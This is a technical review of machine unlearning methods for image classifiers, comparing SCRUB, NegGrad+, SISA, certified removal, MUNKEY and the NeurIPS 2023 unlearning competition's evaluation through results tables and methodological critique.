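| Original | 56.0 ± 3.0 | 31.2 ± 0.5 |
| Retrained | 24.0 ± 1.8 | 14.8 ± 0.2 |
| SCRUB | 19.0 ± 3.9 | 15.1 ± 1.0 |
| Kernel method | 37.5 ± 4.0 | not run |
| EU-k | 47.0 ± 4.8 | 17.9 ± 0.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5 ± 5.3 | 41.1 ± 0.6 |
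| Fisher | 51.5 ± 7.5 | no result |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0 ± 3.1 | 26.8 ± 0.5 |
| CF-k | 54.8 ± 2.0 | 27.3 ± 0.8 |

On CIFAR-5, SCRUB's lead over the kernel method is 18.5 points, far larger than the spread between runs. Its apparent 5-point lead over retraining could be chance. Errors over all five classes are closer together, at 26.7 ± 2.9% for retraining, 25.9 ± 3.1% for SCRUB and 32.6 ± 2.5% for the kernel method.

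The kernel method still came second among the unlearning methods here, as it did with All-CNN on CIFAR-5 and with the ResNet on Lacuna-5. With All-CNN on Lacuna-5 it came third, behind NegGrad+. It usually beat every competitor except the new method, so the conclusion in an early version of the paper that it "performs poorly across the board in terms of unlearning" is too harsh.

The second column shows that the small results don't reliably predict the large ones. EU-k and NegGrad+ performed equally well on CIFAR-5, and both did much worse than the kernel method. On CIFAR-10, EU-k came within about three points of retraining, while NegGrad+ left the model more confused than it had been before unlearning. The kernel method's lead on CIFAR-5 therefore doesn't establish whether it would have done well on CIFAR-10.

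### Tuning, counts and running time

The best value of a hyperparameter can depend on the size of the dataset. One example is β, the weight in the NegGrad+ loss. Both terms of the loss are averages, so the influence of a single image depends on β and on the number of images in its set. The small setting has 475 retained and 25 forgotten images. With β = 0.95, each retained image has a weight of 0.95/475 and each forgotten image a weight of 0.05/25. Both equal 0.002, so learning and unlearning are balanced per image.

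In the large setting, with 39,900 retained and 100 forgotten images, the small setting's β of 0.95 would give each forgotten image 21 times the weight of a retained one. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that the loss explodes quickly when β is too small. They use 0.9999 in the large setting, which gives a forgotten image about 1/25 of the weight of a retained one, or about 1/1,100 when the forget set is a whole class of 4,000 images. Reusing 0.95 there would probably have made NegGrad+ look useless.

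Kurmanji and colleagues tuned some methods more finely than others. The paper lists separate batch sizes and numbers of passes for SCRUB in each of the twelve combinations of network, dataset and type of forget set, but only one β per scale for NegGrad+. They used the public code for the kernel method and Fisher forgetting. They found SCRUB fairly insensitive to α and γ, though they list the difficulty of tuning its opposing objectives as a limitation.

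To summarise the bias-removal results, they counted how often each method was a top performer on forget error. A method qualifies if its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the method with the highest average. There are four small settings (two networks and two datasets) and eight large ones (the same four, each with two types of forget set). Applied to the published averages, with intervals of 1.96 standard errors over three runs, the rule gives these counts:

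- SCRUB is a top performer in all four small settings and five of the eight large ones.
- NegGrad+ is one in three of the small settings and three of the large ones, with a fourth large one that depends on rounding.
- The kernel method is one in a single small setting, All-CNN on Lacuna-5.

The kernel method's one success is no evidence that it forgets well. Fisher forgetting has the highest average in that setting, but its results vary so much between runs that its interval overlaps with every other method's, including that of CF-k, which forgot none of the 25 images. A method can therefore count as successful under this rule simply because another method's results are unstable.

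In the published abstract, Kurmanji and colleagues call SCRUB the only method that is "consistently a top performer for forget quality" across their applications. The bias-removal results in the large setting support this less firmly. With a forget set of 100 images, NegGrad+ had a higher forget error than SCRUB in three of four cases, although it also lowered accuracy more on the retain and test sets.

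Running times are available only for the large setting. SCRUB was between 2 and 8 times as fast as retraining. Fisher forgetting took about 12 to 14 times as long as retraining with the ResNet and 6 to 7 times as long with All-CNN, which makes it pointless in practice at this scale. It stayed in the comparison because, unlike the kernel method, it could finish, so its effect on test error could be measured. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it removed a whole class completely but raised the test error to 26.4 ± 1.4%, against 14.7 ± 0.2% for retraining.

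### What follows for the kernel method

In the small setting, the methods can be compared directly because they all start from the same pretrained networks and use the same data and retrained reference. The results support the conclusion that SCRUB removes class confusion better than the kernel method when a narrow, pretrained network learns from 500 images. They also support the practical point that someone with 40,000 training images and ordinary hardware can run SCRUB but not the kernel method as published.

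The comparison does not show how well the kernel method would forget at the larger scale if it could be run there. The numbers of classes and images, the network width, the forget set and the hyperparameters all differ between the two settings, so it is unclear which change brought EU-k so close to retraining. Treating the eight missing results as failures would confuse the resources the method needs with how well it forgets. Averaging each method over the settings where it was run would compare an average of four results with an average of twelve.

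Kurmanji and colleagues write that their datasets and models "aren't too large, in order to allow comparisons to previous works" that could not run at a larger scale, and they leave larger tests of SCRUB and NegGrad+ to future work. An intermediate experiment that ran the kernel method on 1,000 or 2,000 images, with the network unchanged, would also have helped. It could have shown whether the method's gap to retraining grows with the dataset.

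### CIFAR-5 since 2023

In 2026, Hsu and colleagues tested the kernel method on an enlarged CIFAR-5 of 1,000 images, and their results make the method look better. With half of the airplanes removed, its average gap from the reference model was 3.23 points, compared with 3.97 for SCRUB and 10.55 for NegGrad+. The difference between the kernel method and SCRUB is too small to rank them, since SCRUB's attack score alone had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over three runs. The reference model had already seen the forget set, which is another reason for caution. Still, SCRUB's large lead from 2023 disappears when the methods are measured by closeness to retraining.

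Hsu and colleagues also removed all 200 airplanes, a test missing from the 2023 small setting. The kernel method's accuracy on the four remaining classes then fell to 25% in every run, no better than giving every image the same label. SCRUB failed to forget the class and still recognised about 93% of the airplanes. Tuning may explain SCRUB's failure, because γ was 1 in this test. On the full CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues set γ to 75 and SCRUB forgot the whole class.

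Other recent papers keep SCRUB and NegGrad+ as baselines but test them on larger datasets. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tests both on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In one test, a network unlearned with SCRUB has 0% accuracy on the forgotten data, yet a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features still reaches about 75%, which suggests that SCRUB can hide a class without erasing it. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps Lacuna-10, follows the 2023 appendix in using a pretrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, and adds a vision transformer.

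Tuning has become more systematic as well. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) describes a small manual search for each method, with NegGrad+ weights from 0.01 to 1. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) varies the width of ResNets in 21 steps on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It repeats the search for every model, testing 100 hyperparameter combinations each time for SCRUB.

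## Methods that prescribe how the model is built

SCRUB, NegGrad+ and most other approximate methods start from a trained network. SISA, certified removal, mixed-privacy forgetting and MUNKEY require engineers to prepare the model for deletion before training it. In return, MUNKEY offers near-instant deletion, and the other three offer a mathematical guarantee. The preparation also changes the original model, and often its accuracy, so how these methods compare with others can depend on which retrained model is used as the reference.

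### SISA: separate models on separate data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The engineer splits the training data at random into S shards, divides each shard into R slices, and trains a separate network on each shard, with no exchange of information between networks. Each network trains first on one slice, then on two, and so on up to the full shard, and the engineer saves its weights before adding each slice. At test time, the system combines the networks' predictions by voting on the label or averaging the predicted probabilities.

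Suppose someone withdraws a photograph from slice 30 of shard 7. The engineer reloads the weights that network 7 had before slice 30 and repeats the training from there without the photograph. The other networks weren't trained on it, so they don't change. The new ensemble has the same distribution as one trained without the photograph from the start, so ε and δ are both zero, whatever the type of network. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), this guarantee assumes that people don't choose their deletion requests in response to earlier models. The paper extends the guarantee to requests that do depend on earlier models, using shards drawn independently of one another.

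The engineer must fix the number of shards and slices, the training schedule and the voting rule in advance. The voting rule must not be learned from the training data, or it would need unlearning as well.

A single request requires retraining on at most 1/S of the data. A batch of K requests affects more shards, and the expected share of affected shards is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}.$$

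For a single request, slicing speeds up retraining by a further factor of at most 1.5 on average, although the speed-up is far larger if the deleted example is in the last slice. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices and a batch of requests equal to about 0.003% of each dataset. They measured time by the number of examples that retraining processes. The table shows the speed-up from sharding alone, calculated from the formula, followed by the published speed-up from sharding and slicing together. Purchase contains shopping records in two classes, and Mini-ImageNet contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

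| Dataset | Requests | Sharding alone | Sharding and slicing | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 5.4 times | 8.01 times | 16.7 points |
| Purchase | 8 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up is lower on ImageNet because the larger datasets had more unlearning requests for the same 20 shards. On average, 39 requests affect 86% of the shards and 60 requests affect 95%, which leaves almost no retraining to avoid. Bourtoule and colleagues present the lower speed-up as a result for "complex" tasks, but Mini-ImageNet is also complex and has the highest speed-up of all. They say real requests are much rarer, at around one per million data points.

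The difficulty of the task affects accuracy. With 20 shards, each ImageNet network learns from about 64 images per class, compared with roughly 3,000 for each SVHN network. Across the ImageNet experiments, voting lowered top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five most likely, by an average of 16.14 points. Averaging the probabilities reduced the drop to 11.77 points.

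Transfer learning reduced the accuracy loss much further on another dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-100. With 10 shards, each network had only about 50 images per class, yet the ensemble lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy compared with a single pretrained network. This small loss appears in the abstract alongside the 1.36-times speed-up on ImageNet, but the two results come from different experiments.

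SISA, which MUBox includes among its methods, also needs adapting for some tasks. In *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, Kurmanji and colleagues could not use a majority vote for most of their tasks, so for models that estimate sums and counts, they added up the shards' answers. Deleting a whole class is awkward because random sharding spreads its examples over every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants for this task that divide the data into structured subsets to keep retraining local.

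### Certified removal: one step on a linear model

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) edit a single model. They call a removal "certified" if the unlearned and retrained models satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for every possible training set and every deleted example. Their method certifies removals for linear classifiers, which score an example by a weighted sum of its features. To use it with a deep network, an engineer takes features from a fixed, usually pretrained network and trains only a linear layer on the data that people might withdraw.

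The linear layer minimises

$$L_b(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w^{\top}x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2+b^{\top}w,$$

where ℓ is a convex loss, λ sets the penalty on large weights, and b is a vector of random noise with standard deviation σ, drawn before training. Because the loss is convex and the penalty is positive, L_b has exactly one minimum, w\*. To delete example n, the method takes a Newton step:

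$$w^{-}=w^{*}+H^{-1}\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\lambda w^{*}+\nabla\ell(w^{*\top}x_n,\,y_n),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining examples. If the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step reaches the new minimum exactly and needs no noise. With logistic regression it stops slightly short, at a point where the loss still has a slope. This slope, the gradient residual, could reveal something about the deleted example. The noise vector b hides it by tilting the whole loss in a direction that an attacker doesn't know.

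The noise can hide only a limited residual. The guarantee holds as long as the bounds on the residuals from all deletions so far add up to no more than

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}.$$

The engineer must retrain from scratch when the next deletion would exceed this budget. For logistic regression on features of length at most 1, the worst-case residual from one deletion is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). In an invented case with 100,001 examples and λ = 0.01, each deletion uses up 0.1 of the budget. If σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.28, enough for 22 deletions. Guo and colleagues also compute a tighter bound from the data. On MNIST, it was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound and so allows many more deletions.

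They tested the method with four kinds of features:

| Task | Features | Time to remove | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | none beyond the image itself | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN, ten types of scene | network pretrained on Instagram and ImageNet images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, film reviews | pretrained language model RoBERTa | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, house numbers | network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

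On LSUN, which had a million training images, the model could support more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. This accuracy is lost during training, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Some examples also use up more of the removal budget than others. On MNIST, removing oddly shaped digits required larger changes to the weights than removing typical ones.

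*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that when the number of weights grows with the number of examples, a single Newton step is not enough even for one deletion, because the required noise damages the rest of the model. For m deletions, n examples and t Newton steps, this noise is on the order of (m³/n) raised to the power 2^(t−2). With one deletion and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 for one step and 0.0001 for two, ignoring constants.

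Even with a second step, the loss must be convex. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported, so their method can't certify removal from all the layers of an ordinary deep network. SISA doesn't need a convex loss, because it retrains the affected networks instead of estimating the result of retraining.

### Mixed-privacy forgetting: a core that nobody can withdraw

Mixed-Linear Forgetting, the method that Golatkar and colleagues designed for mixed-privacy settings, gets a convex problem from a deep network by changing the network. The model combines core weights w_c, trained on the core data, with user weights w_u, trained on the data that people might withdraw:

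$$f(x)=f_{w_c}(x)+\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,w_u.$$

The model in use here is itself linear, so the linear approximation introduces no error. Neural tangent kernel forgetting uses a similar linear model, but only to approximate a network trained in the usual way.

The user weights minimise a squared error with a penalty on large weights, so the best deletion step is again a Newton step. The matrix H is too large to store for a ResNet-50. Golatkar and colleagues find the step v by minimising

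$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Hv-g^{\top}v$$

with stochastic gradient descent, where g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set. They can calculate the first term from the network's response to a change v in the weights, without ever building H. Because a few passes over the data give only an approximate answer, they add noise to the weights afterwards. To delete all the user data at once, the engineer sets w_u to zero.

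The guarantee is an upper bound on how much information about the forget set remains in the weights, and hence on how much any attacker could extract. The bound falls with more noise and more optimisation steps, up to a limit set by the batch size. It rises with the share of data deleted and the number of weights.

Golatkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 and a collection of aircraft photographs. They deleted 10% of the training data in ten requests. Each request needed two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, which made unlearning 16 to 25 times faster. The unlearned model closely matched the retrained one in error rates, membership inference attack results and the time needed to relearn the forgotten images.

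The engineer must choose the core data in advance and adapt the network to linear training, for example by replacing its ReLU activations with leaky ReLUs. The method works better when the core data are close to the task. On the aircraft data, adding 30% of the training images to the core improved both accuracy and forgetting, but doing so requires a promise that nobody will withdraw those images.

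Golatkar and colleagues also report accuracy comparable to that of a fully fine-tuned network. They used a weight decay of 0.00001 for that comparison, but 0.0005 or 0.001 for the forgetting experiments, because stronger weight decay makes forgetting easier. They acknowledge that too much weight decay reduces accuracy, so the models that forgot well may not match the reported accuracy.

### MUNKEY: deleting keys instead of editing weights

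*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) introduced MUNKEY (Machine UNlearning via KEY deletion), a method meant to keep information specific to each image outside the network's weights. An external memory stores a key and a token for each training image. A frozen encoder computes the key from the image, and the model learns the token, a short vector, during training. A small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, predicts the label from the image and its token.

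A new image has no token of its own, so MUNKEY computes the image's key, finds the four training images with the most similar keys, makes a prediction with each of their tokens and takes a weighted average of the predictions. Training prepares the network for this by sometimes replacing an image's token with an average of its neighbours' tokens. The neighbours' tokens stay fixed during these steps so that one image doesn't leave traces in another's token. Training also hides either the image or the token at random so that the network doesn't rely on only one of them.

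To delete a photograph, the engineer removes its key and token. This takes almost no time, while the other unlearning methods in the CIFAR-10 tests took 106 to 1,941 seconds. With 64-number tokens, the memory for 50,000 images takes up only about 24 megabytes, but each prediction needs an extra pass through the encoder.

Training on the photograph also changed the network's shared weights, and deletion doesn't reverse that change. Laguna and colleagues therefore describe the separation as "an architectural inductive bias rather than a strict formal guarantee" and test it by experiment. Their results indicate that some influence evidently remains in the weights. After they deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the model still classified 80.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 76.1% for a retrained MUNKEY model. When they deleted a whole CIFAR-10 class, it still classified 3.7% of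 that class's images correctly on average, compared with 0% after retraining.

Laguna and colleagues use two retrained references. Retrain (T), the reference for methods that edit a finished network, is an ordinary ViT-Tiny trained from scratch on the retain set. Retrain (M), the reference for MUNKEY alone, is a complete MUNKEY model trained on the same set with the frozen encoder. The table gives their test accuracies with 10% of the data removed. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that looks up the nearest keys and counts their labels, without any transformer trained on the dataset. DermaMNIST contains photographs of skin conditions.

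| Dataset | Retrain (T) | Retrain (M) | Nearest keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 76.2% | 71.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.7% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| DermaMNIST | 76.5% | 81.3% | 74.6% |

On the first three datasets, most of MUNKEY's higher accuracy probably comes from its encoder, a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet, since the encoder's keys alone come within five points of the full model. On DermaMNIST, the keys alone do worse than an ordinary ViT-Tiny, so MUNKEY's advantage there must come from combining the keys with the trained network.

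### Its own reference, or the best available model

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of reference matters. A sharded ensemble has 88% test accuracy before and after a deletion. A single network has 93% before the deletion and 91% after approximate unlearning. Retraining without the forget set would give 88% for the ensemble and 93% for the single network, so the retrained single network is the best available model.

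| Invented example | Accuracy after deletion | Gap to own reference | Gap to best available model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded ensemble | 88% | 0 points | 5 points |
| Single network | 91% | 2 points | 2 points |

The ensemble does better when each method is compared with its own retrained reference, because deletion did not lower its score, but the single network does better when both are compared with the best available model. The first comparison measures how faithfully a method imitates retraining. Choosing a system to deploy also requires the second, because it includes the five points that the ensemble loses before any deletion. Neither comparison shows whether the single network has forgotten anything, which would take a test on the forget set.

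MUNKEY's published results show the same reversal. The table gives the average gap to each of the two possible references on CIFAR-100 with a random 10% removed, calculated from the published averages. The gap combines test, retain and forget accuracy with the score of a membership inference attack.

| Method | Gap to Retrain (T) | Gap to Retrain (M) |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 7.12 | 16.06 |
| MUNKEY | 19.79 | 2.15 |

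Laguna and colleagues compare each method's gap to its own reference, 7.12 with 2.15. If Retrain (T) were the reference for both, MUNKEY would look far worse than NegGrad+, mainly because MUNKEY is more accurate on new images. A common reference would penalise a method for being better than the reference, so separate references are the right choice for judging removal.

They also argue that separate references prevent the pretrained encoder from giving MUNKEY an unfair advantage, but this is only partly true. On CIFAR-100, Retrain (T) is 40 points more accurate on its training images than on the forget set, which it never saw, while the difference for Retrain (M) is 24 points. An ordinary ViT-Tiny therefore has more to unlearn than MUNKEY before it resembles its reference.

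The attack score is easier to compare across the two architectures, because both references score almost exactly 50%, which is chance. On CIFAR-100, MUNKEY scores 53.3% and NegGrad+ 60.5%, so MUNKEY leaves less for this attack to detect. But on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the two methods tie given the variation between runs, with an average gap of 0.50 for NegGrad+ and 0.52 for MUNKEY.

Some comparisons don't include retrained models as a reference. For example, one table in *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) gives CIFAR-10 accuracies of 90.9% for certified removal, 93.3% for a different method called "certified unlearning" and 95.0% for the paper's own method, DecoRemoval. Without that reference, readers can't tell whether certified removal's lower score comes from the deletion itself or from the way the method builds its model.

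### What a guarantee over pretrained features covers

Pretrained features make these guarantees practical. With them, certified removal can work with a single linear layer, and SISA can keep most of its accuracy with little data per shard. But the guarantees apply only to data used after pretraining. If someone requests deletion of a photograph that was also in the pretraining data, its influence on the features remains.

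Bourtoule and colleagues raised this objection to certified removal. They pointed out that for nonlinear models, Guo and colleagues rely on public pretraining data "for which no guarantees are provided", and concluded that the method is effective only for simple models.

Guo and colleagues give two answers. One is that many practical systems already put a linear model on top of features learned from public data, so only the linear model needs a removal method. This works if nobody can withdraw the public data, but being public doesn't guarantee that. The paper's introduction uses photographs from Flickr users to explain why people might request deletion, and its LSUN features come from a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images.

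Their other solution is to train the feature network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can change the model. If the features satisfy (ε₁, δ₁) and removal from the linear layer satisfies (ε₂, δ₂), the whole system satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). This extends the guarantee to the data used to train the features, but lowers accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the system reached 71.2% accuracy with ε around 0.1 and support for ten removals. This was much better than the 22.7% of a network trained entirely with differential privacy, but far below what ordinary networks achieve on the same dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues also object that differential privacy leaves every example with some influence, however small, while SISA removes it completely.

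The objection to public pretraining also applies to SISA when it uses transfer learning. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the engineer can delete a CIFAR-100 image exactly by retraining one shard's network. But deleting an ImageNet image would require retraining all ten networks after pretraining the ResNet-50 again.

Mixed-privacy forgetting builds the limitation into its definition by assuming that nobody will withdraw core data. Laguna and colleagues treat membership in the pretraining data as out of scope, even on Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the dataset that the encoder was pretrained on. They also tested an encoder trained from scratch on a separate 20% of the dataset, with MUNKEY trained on the other 80%. MUNKEY became less accurate, but it stayed close to its reference and was still more accurate than an ordinary ViT-Tiny. This split rules out overlap between the encoder's data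 and the forget set, but nobody can withdraw data in the 20% without retraining the encoder.

As with neural tangent kernel forgetting, a small gap to retraining can't settle the dispute, because the retrained reference normally uses the same pretrained features. Pretraining can also change the measured scores, so a benchmark should state which data the features were learned from and whether any of it overlaps with the forget set.

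## The NeurIPS 2023 competition: one network and one time limit

The organisers of the 2023 age-predictor competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, fixed the network, its weights, the data and the time allowed for every entry, and a method that didn't fit these conditions could not take part. They did this because, as Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) explained in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, earlier papers had measured forgetting too inconsistently for anyone to compare their methods directly.

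### The task

The original model was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The organisers trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on the CASIA-SURF face dataset, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. The forget set was about 2% of the training images. All of a person's photographs went into the same set, as they would if that person asked for deletion. The forget set covered only two age groups, and most of its images came from the most common group.

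Entrants submitted code that takes the trained network, the retain set and the forget set, and returns new weights. Triantafillou (2023) advised them to start from a supplied notebook and replace only the contents of its unlearning function. According to the Machine Unlearning Competition website, the organisers ran the code on face datasets that entrants could not see. The organisers also kept parts of the scoring secret so that nobody could design a method around them. A public leaderboard showed each submission's score, and the final ranking used a new random split into retain and forget sets. The competition drew 1,121 teams, and according to Pedregosa's slides, 40% of the leaderboard scored above the fine-tuning baseline.

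The code had to run 512 times in eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. Triantafillou and colleagues put the limit at roughly 20% of the retraining time, which implies that retraining took just under five minutes. The slides give 10% instead. The limit rewarded efficient use of the hardware as well as good ideas. For example, the winning team, fanchuan, used larger batches of images to fit in eight epochs instead of six.

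### What the rules exclude

Starting from a finished model rules out any method that must prepare for deletion before training, such as sharded training, mixed-privacy forgetting or MUNKEY. It also rules out amnesiac unlearning, because entrants received only the final weights and no record of the training steps.

The time limit rules out more methods, including Fisher forgetting, which was far slower than retraining in Kurmanji and colleagues' large setting. It also rules out neural tangent kernel forgetting. With roughly 24,000 training images and ten classes, the code would have to compute and invert a kernel matrix of about 240 GB in under a minute.

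There is a good case for both rules. A company that receives a deletion request usually has a trained model already, so it can't use a method that had to be applied before training. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the official description of the scoring, explains that methods must save a lot of time because approximate unlearning generally forgets less well than retraining. The rules also give every method the same retrained reference and leave no gaps in the results.

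A hard limit is crude, though, because it disqualifies a method that needs 25% of the retraining time even if the method forgets perfectly, and it doesn't reward a method for taking 1% instead of 19%. The competition also provides no evidence about the excluded methods, which remain an option for anyone still deciding how to build a system.

### From 512 models to one score

Because retraining and unlearning both involve chance, the organisers ran each submission 512 times from the same original model and compared the 512 resulting models with 512 retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the probability p that each model gave to the correct age group and transformed it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.

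An attack then tries to tell the two groups apart with a simple rule. Some rules use one threshold and assign everything above it to the group with the higher median. Others use two thresholds and assign everything between them to the group whose values are more concentrated. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate for that rule is

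$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\},$$

where δ is a small constant. This is the ε of the (ε, δ)-unlearning inequality, estimated from the models' outputs on one photograph instead of from their weights. A rule that guesses at random has two error rates of 50% and an ε of about 0. The organisers keep the largest ε that any rule achieves, so the strongest attack counts. A cleverer attack outside these two families could still find a larger one.

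Next, they turn each ε into points. Values from 0 to 0.5 fall into the first bin and earn 1 point, values from 0.5 to 1 earn half a point, and the points halve again with each further bin. There are 13 bins, because with 512 models of each kind the largest finite ε is about log 511, or 6.2. The forgetting quality F is the average number of points over the forget set, and the final score is

$$F\times\frac{RA_U}{RA_R}\times\frac{TA_U}{TA_R},$$

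where RA and TA are the average accuracies on the retain set and on test images, U stands for the unlearned models and R for the retrained ones.

This invented example has four forgotten photographs. For simplicity, the strongest attack on each has equal false-positive and false-negative rates, and δ is small enough to ignore.

| Photograph | Both error rates | ε | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.41 | 1 |
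| B | 30% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| D | 5% | 2.94 | 0.031 |

The average is F = 0.445. If the unlearned models have 95% retain accuracy and 81% test accuracy, and the retrained models have 100% and 90%, the final score is 0.445 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.38.

Real scores were much lower. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, describes the entry that came eighth, which averaged 0.094, compared with 0.046 for fine-tuning. A method that left every photograph with an ε just below 2 would score 0.125 if it lost no accuracy. At that ε, an attack with equal error rates is right 88% of the time. An entry could therefore rank very high while many of its models were still easy to tell from retrained ones.

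### The leading entries against earlier methods

Most of the leading entries first damage what the network has learned and then repair it by training on the retain set. They differ mainly in how they do the damage. The winning entry first moves the network's predictions on forgotten images towards equal probabilities for all classes. It then alternates between training normally on the retain set and making the network's outputs on forgotten images unlike those on retained images. The runner-up, from Kookmin University, compares the gradients on the forget and retain sets and resets 30% of the convolutional weights. The third-place entry, by Seif Eddine Achour, adds random noise to the convolutional weights, and the fourth, by Sebastian Oleszko, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes.

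In their 2024 analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues used a more thorough version of the evaluation to compare seven of the top eight entries (they could not reproduce the fifth) with fine-tuning and five earlier methods: SCRUB, NegGrad+, random-label training, SalUn and L1-sparse. SalUn restricts random-label training to the weights that matter most for the forget set, and L1-sparse adds a penalty on large weights to fine-tuning. Several entries beat the earlier methods on both forgetting quality and the final score. Oleszko's entry had the highest forgetting quality, but the accuracy ratios lowered its final score the most. SCRUB kept its retain and test accuracy high but had poor forgetting quality.

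The entrants had a large advantage in tuning. They had eleven weeks to improve their code against the public leaderboard, and Oleszko concluded that hyperparameter tuning was "very important to achieve high scores". To compensate, the organisers tuned the earlier methods directly on the final score, trying 27 hyperparameter combinations for most of them. They acknowledge that this did not remove the advantage, since the entrants had designed whole methods for that score. The result is good evidence that the entries do better in this setting and by this score, but weaker evidence that they are better methods in general.

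They may not lead on the measures that most papers use, either. The retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 93.6% for the fine-tuned models. But several methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different forgetting quality, because two groups of models can have the same average accuracy but differ on individual photographs.

### A stable ranking within one setting

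The organisers also tested whether versions of the evaluation that need less compute would rank the methods in the same order. The most thorough version repeats the whole procedure 20 times with new models each time. The table shows how many models each version has to train for 20 estimates of forgetting quality, with 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models per estimate.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Ranking |
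|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | the standard for comparison |
| Resampling from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | same |
| One set of models for all estimates | 1,024 | 1,024 | same |
| A single original model | 1 | 1,024 | underrates the winner |

The competition used the last version, with 512 models and one estimate. Fanchuan's method adds no noise, so its results vary little when every run starts from the same weights, while retrained models vary a good deal. It won despite this disadvantage. The ranking also held when the organisers chose the attack thresholds on one set of models and measured ε on another.

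Each submission received only one estimate, so small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Ahn and colleagues' best algorithm averaged 0.094, but one of its runs scored 0.102. The fifth-placed team used one method for some of the 512 runs and another for the rest. A split of 246 and 266 runs scored 0.0785, and the reverse split scored 0.0756.

All these checks vary the measurement and keep the network, the photographs and the hyperparameters the same. They support using a version of this metric that takes less compute, but they can't show whether the same methods would rank highest on another dataset or with a vision transformer. Even in the same setting, a different kind of metric may change the ranking. A simple membership inference attack ordered the entries differently, although its results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

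There is little evidence from other settings, partly because the metric takes so much compute. Training each model takes about five minutes, so the most thorough version would take one machine more than four months for a single dataset and forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues say they studied only two unlearning problems, with one architecture and one training algorithm, partly because of the compute required. With a fixed amount of compute, a benchmark that covers more settings has to measure each one less precisely.

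### Whether entrants tuned to one network

The 1,121 teams spent weeks fitting their methods to one network, which is an obvious objection to the competition, and some clearly fitted their methods to the scoring too. Ahn and colleagues first chose which layers to reset by their importance, measured by Fisher information, and scored 0.049, slightly below fine-tuning. Choosing layers at random raised the score to 0.062. They attribute the lower score to the importance measure picking the same layers in every run, which made the 512 models too similar to one another. Someone who needs to remove data from a single model, once, has less reason to prefer the random choice.

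Other choices suited the dataset. When Achour's method repairs the network, it gives full weight to images from the most common age group and 5% to all others. The weights are hard-coded for ten classes and the age distribution of CASIA-SURF.

The organisers tested how well the methods transfer with FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They made the test easier by cutting the dataset to 30,400 images, to match the size of CASIA-SURF, and by again removing all the images of chosen users, 467 in total. They ran each method once with its old hyperparameters and once after light tuning, in which they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters.

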